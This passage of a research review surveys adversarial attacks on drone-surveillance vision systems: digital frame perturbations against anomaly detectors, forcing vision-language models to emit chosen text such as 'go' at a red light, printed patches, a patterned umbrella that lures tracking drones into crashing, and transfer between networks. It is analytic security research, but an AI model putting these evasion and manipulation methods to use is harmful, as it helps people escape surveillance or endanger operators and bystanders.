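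However, AUROC ignores the alarm threshold, so it doesn't show what an operator would notice. Suppose the alarm sounds for any frame that scores above 0.5. If an attack leaves abnormal frames at 0.2 and normal ones at 0.3, the alarm never sounds, but if it leaves them at 0.7 and 0.9, the alarm sounds constantly. The AUROC is 0% in both cases, but only the first would help someone who wants to hide. A real attacker would also have little reason to raise the scores of normal frames, since hiding only requires lowering the scores of abnormal ones.

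The budget, on the other hand, is probably smaller than a real attacker would use. Nafez and colleagues chose half a brightness step largely because their hardened detector, FrameShield, stopped learning properly when they trained it with larger changes. An attacker has no such reason to keep the changes small. Video also gives an attacker many values to change, about 15 million in a clip of 100 frames at 224 × 224 pixels. With that many values, the advantage over random signs in the linear example would grow from 388 to nearly 3,900. This calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size as the input grows, which may not be true of a trained network, but it suggests why such a small budget was enough.

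All of these experiments used recorded files. To attack a working system the same way, an attacker would have to break into the camera or the video stream. Van Lier and colleagues mention physical access during maintenance and cyber-attacks during software updates as possible ways in. They think a successful attack on a well-protected military system is unlikely but would have severe consequences.

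The footage is not from drones either. For UCF-Crime, Nafez and colleagues used only 150 of the 290 test videos to reduce computing time. Switching to drone footage would probably matter little to an attacker who can alter the video stream, because the gradient is as easy to compute for a moving background as for a still one. It would matter much more to an attacker trying to get the same effect by changing what the camera sees.

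### Why attacking every frame works better

The attacker could aim at the score of the whole video instead. Detectors trained with weak labels compute one, often simply the highest frame score. But this score depends on a single frame. If each frame's score depends only on that frame,

∇ max(f(x₁), …, f(x_k)) = ∇f(x_j),

where f is the scoring function, x₁ to x_k are the frames and x_j is the one with the highest score. The gradient for every other frame is zero.

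Suppose three frames score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. An attack on the highest score changes only the first frame until its score drops below 0.88, then changes only the frame that now has the highest score, and so on. An attack on all the frame scores changes all three frames at every step.

Nafez and colleagues compared attacking the whole-video score with attacking every frame's score. They tested their own detector before hardening it, with a budget of 2/255 and only the abnormal videos. Without any attack, its AUROC was 55.7% on the abnormal videos of TAD and 68.5% on those of MSAD. Attacking the highest frame score left the AUROC between 45.4% and 51.2% on three collections. With three gentler ways of combining the frame scores, which let more than one frame influence the result, it ended between 39.3% and 49.7%. These attacks on the whole-video score thus brought the detector to about the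 level of guessing or a little below. Attacking every frame's score lowered the AUROC to between 0.0% and 0.6%, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed.

The comparison somewhat favours the frame attack, because AUROC measures the order of the frames and only the frame attack tries to change that order. Someone who wants to hide a fight needs to push the video's highest score below the threshold, and the attack on the whole-video score tries to do this on an abnormal video. These figures don't measure how often it succeeds. But a live swarm has no finished video to score and raises alarms stretch by stretch, so an attacker has to keep every stretch below the threshold. The frame attack is the better model of that task. An owner who tested a detector only against attacks on the whole-video score would also greatly overestimate how well the detector resists attack.

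### Small models that look for violence

Nafez and colleagues attacked detectors that cover many kinds of event. *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models* (Shumilin, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, covers only violence. Shumilin trained two networks to label still images as violent or not. Each had fewer than 10 million weights, small enough to run on a phone or a camera. Before any attack, they recognised 98% and 95% of violent images.

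He then attacked 100 violent images with several methods and counted how often the label changed to non-violent. The budget was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under four brightness steps. Besides FGSM, he used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which both look for the smallest change that flips the label. All four methods need the model's weights. HopSkipJump uses only the labels the model returns for many altered images, from which it estimates the direction in which to change the image.

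| Attack | Needs the weights | Success on SwiftFormer-S | Success on RepViT-M1.1 | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 87% | 100% | 0.03 s |
| DeepFool | Yes | 90% | 88% | 0.3 s |
| Auto-PGD | Yes | 100% | 100% | 4 s |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | 100% | 100% | 130 s |
| HopSkipJump | No | 34% | 77% | 330 s |

Auto-PGD, which uses the network's weights, succeeded every time and took about four seconds, while HopSkipJump, which works without them, took more than five minutes per image and often failed. The gap differs a lot between the two networks, though, and HopSkipJump's 77% success rate on one of them is high enough to worry an owner who relies on keeping the weights secret. That rate depends on the attacker being able to query the network freely. The table includes only one method that works without the weights, so a better one might narrow the gap.

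Computing time matters when an attacker alters live video, because 30 frames a second leaves about 0.033 seconds for each frame. On the computer that Shumilin used, FGSM could only just keep up, and Auto-PGD would fall behind at once. An attacker could use faster hardware, fewer rounds, or a fixed pattern like the one from TNO, which takes long to compute but no time to add to each frame. In daylight video, such a pattern lowered detection by 75% on average for seven types of vehicle that van Lier and colleagues had not used to compute it.

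Shumilin also tried two attacks that change only a few values by a large amount. One uses the weights to choose the most influential pixels, and it worked on 13% of the images for one network and 3% for the other. The other searches by trial and error, guided by the network's confidence, and it worked on 39% and 14%. In successful attempts, each attack changed between 120 and 160 values on average. Knowing the weights helped little here, which fits the formula for the linear model, in which an attack gets its strength from adding up a very large number of tiny changes.

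The thesis covers only two models, one training set and 100 still images. With so few images, a result of 34% could easily be off by nine percentage points. Shumilin didn't test the attacks through a camera or round the altered images to whole brightness steps. Rounding should matter less here than it would with a budget of half a step, since this budget allows three whole steps.

### Detectors that describe the scene in words

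Some newer detectors use a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. An encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, a language model uses them to write a description, and the system uses the description to decide whether the scene is abnormal. One might hope that a system able to describe a fight would be harder to fool with faint changes to the pixels.

Nafez and colleagues tested two such systems with the same number of rounds. For each video, they chose a false sentence that either denied any abnormal event or reported a car crash, then altered the frames to make that sentence more likely. Because a language model writes each word based on those before it, they fed it the false sentence and computed the gradient from the probability it assigned to each next word. On UCF-Crime, Holmes-VAU fell from 88.9% to 14.2% and LAVAD from 80.3% to 18.7%. On ShanghaiTech,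 Holmes-VAU ended at 16.0% and LAVAD at 21.4%. The scores after the attack are somewhat higher than those of the seven conventional detectors, but still far below what guessing would score.

Nafez and colleagues think that Holmes-VAU did worse because it takes in 12 frames at once, which gives the attacker more values to change. This explanation agrees with the linear formula, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from only two systems, which also differ in their encoders and language models.

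In *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, the public model PaliGemma 2 receives a picture of a red traffic light and a question asking whether to stop or go. The attacker knows the model and the question but can change only the picture. PGD alters the picture to raise the logit for "go" relative to the logit for "stop". After four rounds, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 by 13.7 to 5.6.

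The same method made the model answer "eject", a word unrelated to the question. A conventional detector can only give a wrong score, but this kind of model can produce text that its designers never planned for. That could cause trouble if the swarm's software uses the text to decide, for instance, where the drones go next.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that attacks with full access to the model typically succeed at high rates, and it treats them as an upper bound on a system's vulnerability. The survey deals more with vision-language models in general than with surveillance.

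*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes that the attacker has full access to the image encoder but not to the language model. The attacker alters a picture until the encoder's output resembles its output for a different scene, and the language model then describes the wrong scene. In one example, it describes a military tank as an ambulance. If a swarm uses a public encoder, an attacker can prepare such a picture on a downloaded copy, even if the owner keeps the rest of the detector secret.

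## Whether an attack survives printing, distance and flight

An attacker on the ground can't set a drone's pixel values directly, but can print a pattern and wear it, carry it or lay it on a roof. The printer, the light, the drone's position and the camera then determine what reaches the network. Nafez and colleagues reversed the rankings of seven detectors by changing pixels by half a brightness step, but a passing cloud changes pixels by far more. A physical attack therefore needs large, visible changes, usually to a small part of the picture.

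Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, describe a physical attacker as one who controls only objects and surroundings outside the system. They consider a physical attack more realistic than a digital one, which edits the image data directly, although most research has studied digital attacks. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, describe how an attacker computes and manufactures a pattern, the camera records it, and the recording misleads the network. They warn that the pattern can lose some or all of its effect during this process.

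A printed attack pattern can fail in many ways. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and shade darkens the colours they do print. A flat print looks narrower from the side, and a print on cloth distorts when the cloth folds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 20 centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, which blurs any detail smaller than that. More detail disappears when the drone compresses its video or when software shrinks the frame to fit the network.

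### One pattern for many conditions

The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. The attacker simulates many ways in which a camera might record the pattern, and looks for a single pattern that works well on average. Against an anomaly detector, this means finding

P* = argmin_P E_(t∼T) [ S( t(x, P) ) ].

Here x is the scene, P is the pattern and S is the anomaly score. Each t is one set of conditions, such as an angle, distance and brightness, and T is the range from which the simulation draws them. E is the average, which a computer estimates from a random sample. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an attacker who has the weights can improve the pattern step by step, much as in a digital attack.

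The method partly resolved the doubt that Lu and colleagues raised in the same year about moving cameras. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports solid objects that fooled image classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints. But the attacker has to guess the range T in advance, and a wider range means that one pattern must work under more conditions.

Minimising the average score is also a poor goal for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5 and there are ten equally likely conditions. One pattern lowers the score to 0.1 in nine of them but leaves it at 0.9 in the tenth, an average of 0.18. Another lowers it to 0.4 in all ten. An attacker using EOT would favour the first pattern because its average is lower, even though it sets off the alarm in one condition and the second never does. The attacker could minimise the highest score instead, but there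 may be no pattern that stays below the threshold in every condition.

### How many pixels the pattern gets

Height limits an attack more strictly than colour does. For a camera that looks straight down, an object's length in the picture is

p = f × s / h,

where p is the length in pixels, s is the real length in metres, h is the height in metres and f is the focal length in pixels. Take a 4K camera with frames of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 70 degrees. Its focal length is 1,920 / tan 35°, or about 2,742 pixels. Many networks work on a smaller picture, though. If software cuts out the middle square of the frame and shrinks it to 224 × 224 pixels, the focal length drops to about 284 pixels.

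| Height | Length of 1 m in the 4K frame | Pixels in a 1 m square, 4K frame | Length of 1 m after shrinking | Pixels in a 1 m square after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 548 | 300,700 | 57 | 3,230 |
| 10 m | 274 | 75,200 | 28 | 809 |
| 20 m | 137 | 18,800 | 14 | 202 |
| 40 m | 69 | 4,700 | 7 | 51 |
| 60 m | 46 | 2,090 | 5 | 22 |
| 120 m | 23 | 520 | 2 | 6 |

The number of pixels a printed patch covers falls with the square of the drone's height. The hypothetical linear detector from the worked example gives a violent scene a logit of +2. If a printed square one metre wide changes each of its colour values by half the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the logit, then from 20 metres it lowers the logit by about 3.0. The score falls to 0.26 and the alarm doesn't sound. From 40 metres the same square lowers the logit by only 0.76, so the score is still 0.78 and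 the alarm sounds. A digital attacker can change the whole frame at any height, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

Distance protects a swarm from printed patterns mostly at heights where the swarm can't recognise behaviour anyway. A person seen from directly above is roughly half a metre wide, which at 120 metres is about one pixel in the shrunken picture, too little to recognise a punch. The swarm has to fly lower, zoom in or crop the frame, and each of these also gives the pattern more pixels. A camera that can tell a punch from a wave will probably also record a bold pattern on a jacket, since an arm and a jacket are similar in size. The drone in *Eye in the Sky* filmed violence from two to eight metres up, where a print would have plenty of pixels.

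### An umbrella that draws a drone in

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, tested printed patterns against drones that follow a person. The user selects somebody on the screen, and a neural network called a tracker draws a box around that person in each new frame. The drone turns to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size.

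The person being followed opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker draw a smaller box around one part of the umbrella. A shrinking box normally means the person is walking away, so the control software moves the drone closer. The attacker might then catch the drone with a net gun, interfere with its sensors from nearby or knock it down.

How far the drone comes follows from the same camera formula. Suppose it starts at distance d₀, the umbrella is λ times as long as the person, and the box is r times as long as the umbrella. The drone stops where the false box is as long as the original one:

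d = λ × r × d₀.

If the umbrella is as long as the person and the box is half as long as the umbrella, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 6 metres. To bring the drone within half a metre, the box would have to shrink to about 4% of the umbrella's length. Xie and colleagues therefore used simulated views of the whole approach to compute a second, "progressive" version of the pattern, which keeps shrinking the box as the drone gets nearer.

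They computed the patterns with full knowledge of four public trackers. Three belong to the SiamRPN family, and the fourth, MixFormer, uses the newer transformer design. They filmed four people in six places, including grass fields, car parks and a road, using a drone that follows people from at most 20 metres away. This gave 23 training videos (11,898 frames) and 25 test videos (13,594 frames).

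Before any patterns were printed, they were added to the test videos by computer. An attempt counted as a success if the box was small enough, lay wholly on the umbrella and had high enough confidence for the drone to act on it. Averaged over many thresholds for size and confidence, the progressive pattern succeeded in 53.6% of frames and the simpler one in 33.9%. An umbrella showing a photograph of the person succeeded in 36.0%, so the simpler pattern was no better than a photograph on this measure. When both the person and the place were new, the progressive pattern succeeded in 34.0% of frames and the photograph in 12.6%.

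An attack can be useful despite a low percentage here, because the average includes very strict settings. Xie and colleagues point out that a pattern that always halves the box, and never does better, would score about 50% and still halve the distance. This slightly overstates the effect, because their success measure compares areas and their distance formula compares lengths. A box with half the area is still 71% as long, so with an umbrella as long as the person, the drone would stop at 71% of its starting distance, not 50%.

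### White-box tests with a drone carried by hand

The physical tests against known trackers used a drone the group had built, with a camera of only 640 × 480 pixels. A team member carried the drone instead of flying it, for safety and to make distances easier to measure, and walked towards the umbrella until the box was as large as it had been at the start. The team repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, in the same place and with the same person as in the training videos.

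With every tracker and every umbrella, the drone ended within 9 metres, the range of the net gun. This is weaker evidence than the result for collisions because, if the seven starting points were a metre apart, four were already within 9 metres and the umbrella had to draw the drone closer only from 10, 11 and 12 metres. The simpler pattern never brought the drone within half a metre with any of the four trackers, while the progressive pattern did so every time with both trackers on which the group tested it.

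Carrying the drone tests the main idea, that errors in the bounding box add up and make the drone move closer, but it leaves out wind, vibration, control delays and any safety software that might stop a drone before it hits something. The camera also stays near the ground, whereas a flying drone's camera usually points down at an angle.

Range and angle also limit the attack. Xie and colleagues filmed the umbrellas with a 4K phone from various distances and ran the trackers on the recordings afterwards. The patterns worked well up to 20 metres, and some still had an effect at 30 or 40. That covers the range at which consumer drones normally follow people. A police drone with a strong zoom can stay much further away. The zoom may give the pattern enough pixels, but the person below may not notice the drone and so wouldn't know where to point the umbrella.

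In simulation, the effect held up when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the camera, but weakened greatly at 30 degrees. One person can easily aim that well at one drone, but aiming at two is harder. An umbrella pointed midway between two drones is within 10 degrees of both only if they are at most 20 degrees apart as seen from the umbrella, or about 7 metres apart at a distance of 20 metres. A swarm that surrounds its target would usually be more spread out.

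### Flights against drones on sale

The group then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing which trackers the drones used. The umbrella that worked had a pattern computed on MixFormer.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
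| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

These drones flew, so the trials are better evidence about flight than the tests with the carried drone, even though the attacker knew less. On the controller of the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the tracking box jumped to a small area of the umbrella, and the drone then descended at 2.5 metres a second while flying forwards at 5 metres a second. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten repeated tests, so the pattern mattered, not just the umbrella covering the person.

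The two drones that crashed had started only about two metres away. The drone that started at a more typical surveillance distance came closer in most flights but never hit anything. Xie and colleagues suspect that this drone checks its tracking result in ways that the lighter models do not. Ten flights are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With six successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

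Bystanders would probably not intervene. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 79% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, and only 10 picked the patterned umbrella as the most suspicious of nine. An operator watching the drone's video might still wonder why somebody was crouching behind an umbrella and pointing it at the camera.

The umbrella attack targeted tracking, not the detection of abnormal behaviour. A tracker searches for a person somebody has already selected, looking near that person's last known position. It doesn't compute an anomaly score or decide whether an event deserves an alarm. The result is most relevant after detection, when a controller assigns the swarm's drones to follow targets. At that stage, an umbrella might draw in the drone following its owner, but it would not have stopped the swarm from noticing the owner.

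### Patterns carried by another drone

A pattern on the ground works only when it is in the camera's view. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed attaching the pattern to a second drone, which can hold it in front of the victim's camera. The second drone can stay close enough for the pattern to fill a good part of the frame, which avoids the problem of height. The researchers tested the idea only on recorded images and left flight tests for future work.

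The target was PULP-Frontnet, a public network for a tiny drone called the Crazyflie. It takes greyscale images of 160 × 96 pixels and estimates a person's position and the direction they are facing, which the drone uses to follow them. The attackers knew the network's weights. They looked for a printed image that would make the network report a position they chose, wherever the person stood.

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, flew the attack. The carrier had one print on each side and turned to show whichever it needed. Its task was to pull the victim along a smooth curve that reached half a metre to either side, while the victim's own software tried to follow a person. The group measured how far the victim was, on average, from the curve the attackers wanted:

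- With only the person present, it was 0.57 metres away.
- With only the attacking drone present, it was 0.47 metres away.
- With both present, it was 0.34 metres away.

The attack had an effect, but an average error of 0.34 metres is large for a curve only a metre wide. The best figure was also partly due to luck, because in the second half of that flight the person distracted the victim from the attacking drone and happened to walk in a way that brought the victim closer to the curve. The print also caused so much air resistance that the drone carrying it couldn't fly fast. The flights fell well short of the "full control" over the victim's movements described in the earlier paper's abstract.

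The experiment also shows that even a small difference between two networks can make an attack less accurate. The Crazyflie stores the network's weights as rounded whole numbers to save memory. In a computer test of the rounded network, the best print computed on the original network worked, but the best one computed on the rounded network had an average error about 12% lower.

A small print held close to one drone's camera is hardly visible to the others, so an attacker might need a carrier for each drone to disturb the whole swarm. The swarm might flag these carriers as anomalies, since they would be unusual objects in the air.

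### Cars seen from above

Tests on aerial vehicle detectors are closer to a surveillance drone's task, because the network has to find objects without being told where they are. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) fine-tuned the object detector YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars, then attacked it with full access to the network. They tried to lower its objectness score, which is its confidence that an area contains an object.

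One study compared a print on a car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.84 metres, with strips laid on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. In digital tests the strips did best, cutting the objectness score by 85.5% on average. Outdoors the roof print was more effective, cutting the score by between 65.7% and 80.3%.

Woo and Lee attribute the change of order to the roof print's more consistent visibility, which the pixel formula supports. From 60 metres, the 4K camera in the table would record the strip as about 9 pixels wide, while the roof print would cover about 54 by 38 pixels. A small blur or shadow can spoil a strip that narrow but leaves much of the larger print intact. Whatever the cause, an attacker who had relied on the computer test alone would have chosen the wrong design, even knowing every weight of the network.

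Adding simulated weather while computing the patterns, as EOT suggests, did not necessarily make the attack stronger and could even weaken it. A plausible reason is that a pattern has limited room, so making it work in fog may reduce its effect in sunshine.

These results suggest that printed patterns can work even when seen from above. However, a parked car is easy to hide because its roof is flat, stiff and faces the camera, and the detector in this test processes each image separately. A lower objectness score also doesn't always make a car disappear, because the score may still be above the detector's threshold.

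### Why traffic signs were harder to hide than expected

The best evidence that attacks have weak effects outside the laboratory comes from cars on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stickers from earlier research could hide stop signs and speed limit signs from commercial cars. Four of the six researchers later also worked on the umbrella, so the two results don't come from rival groups.

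One study tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the public network used to compute the sticker, using four car models from leading brands. The sticker had no effect in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving. Both findings can be true because an attack that works reliably on one product may fail on another.

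The attackers in the study of commercial cars didn't know the cars' networks, which may explain part of the failure. Wang and colleagues found another likely reason, which is that a car remembers a recognised sign and its position until it has driven past. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas making the car see a sign that isn't there takes only one success.

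They recalculated the results of earlier attacks with this memory taken into account. Some attacks that had seemed to work in about 50% to 90% of cases now worked in 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. This figure matters more for a well-informed attacker, because the failures cannot be explained by not knowing the weights. The attacks still fooled the network in many frames, but the car needed only the few frames in which they failed.

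### Hiding an action that lasts many seconds

A surveillance swarm has a similar memory if a single high score sends an alert to an operator, who won't forget it when the next score is low. Suppose a fight lasts 20 seconds, the detector scores it once a second, and a pattern keeps each score below the threshold with probability q. If success in one second had nothing to do with success in the next, the chance of hiding the whole fight would be

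q²⁰.

If a pattern works in 90% of the seconds, and each second is independent, the attacker has only a 12% chance of suppressing all 20 scores that one drone produces during the fight. If six drones watched the fight and any one of them could raise the alarm, the attacker would have to suppress 120 scores, and the chance would fall to about three in a million. To have an even chance against a single drone, the attacker would need a pattern that worked in 96.6% of the seconds.

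The true chance is probably higher, because successive views are similar. A pattern that works now will often work a second later, and if a pattern worked either in every view or in none, the chance would stay at 90% however long the drones watched. The same applies between drones that watch from nearly the same direction. Only flights could show how strongly the failures are correlated. Many studies report success rates averaged over separate frames, which don't reveal this. An owner who sets the system to alert only after several high scores in a row will get fewer false alarms, but will also miss an attack that fails only occasionally.

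An action is also harder to disguise with a printed pattern than an object is. Someone in a fight turns, bends and raises their arms, so the print on a jacket folds, disappears behind an arm or faces away from the camera. The umbrella worked because its owner could hold it still and aim it, which is hardly possible while hitting somebody. The victim wears no pattern, and a detector that scores the whole scene may react to a person falling or to bystanders running away, even if the pattern fully disguises the attacker's movements.

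How much this helps depends on the detector. *Eye in the Sky* labels each person separately, so a jacket whose pattern made it misplace the wearer's limbs might be enough to hide that person's violence. If a detector instead analyses whole frames from a short clip, the pattern has to outweigh everything else in the scene that looks abnormal, even as people move.

Having several drones watch from different angles makes the attack even harder. A pattern meant for a drone overhead has to be on the shoulders or a hat, and one meant for a drone at the side has to be on the chest, back or sleeves. Each has to work at a different distance and in different light. The attacker can include all of this in the simulation, but the umbrella design allowed for only 5 degrees of aiming error in each direction, and a person surrounded by drones would need a pattern that works from every side. If the score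 rises briefly, the drones may also fly closer, which gives them new angles and a sharper picture when the pattern is already failing. None of the experiments described here tried to hide an action under these conditions.

Causing a false alarm is much easier. A pattern that raises the score above the threshold in one second out of ten has an 88% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 20 seconds, if each second is independent. The attacker can choose the place and the time of day, use a large, stiff print and hold it still. No real fight is needed, and the pattern only has to make one drone report something.

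## How much of the model an attacker must know

Researchers who had the target network's weights got the best results with printed patterns. But one of their patterned umbrellas also drew in three commercial drones whose tracking software they had never seen, so an attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing the whole network.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute | What the attacker has to guess |
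|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | The exact gradient, and whether a pattern works on test pictures | Where the cameras will be, and the light |
| Architecture only | The exact gradient of a similar network | The weights, the training videos, and whether a pattern works on the real network |
| Outputs only | An estimate of the gradient, from many queries | The design of the network |
| Nothing | Patterns for some other network, or attacks that ignore the network | Almost everything about the detector |

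Only the attacker in the first row can properly test patterns before the attack, by running the network on test pictures and discarding every pattern that fails. An attacker who knows only the architecture may not learn that a pattern fails until the alarm goes off.

The second row probably describes the most realistic case for a well-prepared outsider, because designs are often public but trained weights seldom are. An attacker in this position can train a substitute network with the same design but its own weights. The attacker then computes a pattern that fools the substitute and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the swarm's network.

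Training a substitute can take little time and hardware. Nafez and colleagues trained the unhardened version of their anomaly detector in about four hours on two gaming graphics cards. They started from a public feature extractor and public test collections, and an attacker could do the same. But the attacker wouldn't know which videos the swarm's owner had used, or what the owner had counted as normal.

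### Why similar networks make the same mistakes

Two networks trained on the same task with similar pictures tend to learn to use the same features, even if their weights start from different random numbers. If both recognise a car from above by its windscreen and corners, a pattern that disguises those features can fool both. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2014 for why an attack designed for one network can work on another. Some networks also share weights because their owners started with the same public feature extractor.

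For small changes, the effect on the target's logit is roughly

shift ≈ ε × Σ sign(sᵢ) × tᵢ,

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the gradients for input i in the substitute and in the target. Inputs on which the two signs agree help the attacker, and the others push the wrong way. In the hypothetical linear detector, a substitute that gets 70% of the signs right lowers the logit by only 1.18, compared with 2.95 for a perfect copy. The violent scene's score drops from 0.88 to 0.69 and the alarm still sounds. A less obvious fight with a logit of +1 would go unreported.

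Larger changes can make up for a poor substitute. If the attacker can change each value by four brightness steps instead of half a step, the shift is eight times as large, and 55% correct signs are enough to silence the alarm for the clear scene too. Visible patches change pixels by much more than four steps, so a rough substitute may work if the patch covers enough of the picture. Real networks are less predictable than this example, because the agreement between two gradients varies from image to image.

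### Same design, different weights

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas tested transfer on pictures taken from drones in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2023). They used VisDrone, a public collection of more than 10,000 still images, and attacked YOLOv5, an object detector that comes in several sizes. The small version has 7.2 million weights and the large one has 46.5 million.

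The researchers computed a patch on one small network, with full access to it, and pasted the patch onto cars so that it covered 30% of the box around each car. They counted the cars that the detector had found without the patch but missed with it. Some of the networks had started from weights trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and the others from scratch.

| Network under attack | Starting weights | Cars hidden |
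|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 Small, the network used to compute the patch | COCO | 78.1% |
| YOLOv5 Small | From scratch | 75.7% |
| YOLOv5 Large | COCO | 79.0% |
| YOLOv5 Large | From scratch | 69.0% |

When the target network had the same architecture but different weights, the attack lost 2.4 percentage points. Even the larger network gave little protection, and Shrestha and colleagues attribute all of these differences to normal variation between repeated experiments. They think the patch transfers because the small and large versions of the network have similar final stages and differ mainly in how many layers extract features, so both respond to similar parts of an image.

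In this test, patch size mattered far more than knowing the weights. Even with full access, a patch covering 20% of the box hid only 41% of the cars. An attacker who knew only the architecture but used a big patch would have hidden more cars than one who had the weights and used a small patch.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude from these results that an attacker needs to know only the architecture. The results don't support a claim that broad, because all four networks were trained on the same VisDrone images. The attacker lacked the target's weights but had its training data, whereas a real outsider would probably have to use other data. The experiment also tested only digital patches and networks from one family.

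With full access, a patch on people worked even better than one on cars, cutting the small network's average precision for people from 0.68 to 0.03. But the transfer test covered only cars, since most people in the pictures were too small.

### Why the umbrella patterns transferred badly

The results of the umbrella experiments were much less favourable to the attacker. Xie and colleagues tested each pattern on trackers other than the one they had computed it for, using the same test videos and the same strict measure of success.

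| Umbrella | On the tracker it was computed for | On other trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive pattern, which keeps shrinking the box as the drone approaches | 53.6% | 4.0% |
| Simpler pattern | 33.9% | 13.1% |

The progressive pattern worked better than the simpler one when the attacker knew the tracker, but worse when the attacker didn't. It kept about 7% of its success on other trackers, while the simpler pattern kept nearly 40%. Xie and colleagues say the progressive pattern's nested structure suits one particular model. The best of the simpler patterns looks like a small standing person, which any tracker of people should respond to.

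The patch on the cars kept at least 88% of its success on the other networks. The difference is probably due in part to the task. Hiding a car only requires pushing the detector's confidence below a threshold, which can be done in many ways. The umbrella has to make the detector produce a small box that lies entirely on the umbrella, with high confidence. A second network can easily react to the pattern without making that particular mistake.

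The trackers also differed more than the YOLOv5 networks did. Three belong to the SiamRPN family but use different feature extractors, and the fourth is a transformer. A shared family is therefore a poor guide to whether a pattern will transfer. Since the two studies differ in both task and networks, the effect of the task can't be separated from that of the networks.

The 13.1% average combines different results for different umbrellas. The human-shaped pattern, computed on the transformer MixFormer, reached 18.2% on the other trackers and was the only one that worked on the commercial drones. The patterns computed on the SiamRPN trackers failed on all three commercial drones. One of these failed patterns had almost the same distribution of brightness as the successful one, so strong colours alone don't explain the result. Xie and colleagues also cite earlier research in which attacks computed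 on transformers transferred better than those computed on older designs.

When a drone follows a person, one mistake can also lead to more. A tracker compares each new frame with its first picture of the selected person, so a small figure on an umbrella is a plausible match while the real person crouches behind it. The tracker also searches near its last box, so once the box has jumped to the umbrella, the next search starts there. The attack only needs the drone to make the mistake once and stay with it, whereas a high average score would require the mistake in most frames under the strictest settings.

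It is less clear that the attacker needed a neural network at all. In the same test videos, an umbrella with a photograph of the person scored 36.0%, well above the computed patterns' scores on trackers they weren't made for. But Xie and colleagues had searched for the size that worked best on these trackers, and the photograph did much worse when both the person and the place were new. In the commercial flights, they compared the successful umbrella only with a plain black one and their other patterns, so a photograph might have worked there too.

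### Detectors from different families

Attackers who also don't know the architecture have to pick a substitute from the public networks. A substitute with an architecture similar to the target's will probably work better than a dissimilar one. In one scenario of *SwitchPatch* (2025), an attack computed on YOLOv3 worked in 50.0% of cases on YOLOv5 and in 26.1% on EfficientDet, a detector from another family. An attack computed on YOLOv5 worked in 46.9% of cases on YOLOv3 and in 30.9% on EfficientDet. The paper suggests that networks with similar architectures use the surroundings of an object in similar ways.

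However, even versions of the same network can differ a lot in how well they resist an attack. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patterns on several YOLO versions. The patterns lowered average precision by about 0.37 on average, but by only 0.18 on YOLOv9e, the most resistant version. An attacker who knew only that the target was a version of YOLO could not be sure how well the patterns would work.

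Other researchers get better results across detector families by designing attacks to transfer from the start. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports an average success rate of over 54% on high-resolution driving images, against seven detectors that were not used to compute the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN, although its attacks generally worked better on one image collection than on the other. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes patterned clothing that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street, a view closer to a drone's than in most such tests, and reports that it transfers better than earlier designs. These studies measure success differently, so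 their percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, but their results suggest that the 4% from the umbrella tests may not be typical.

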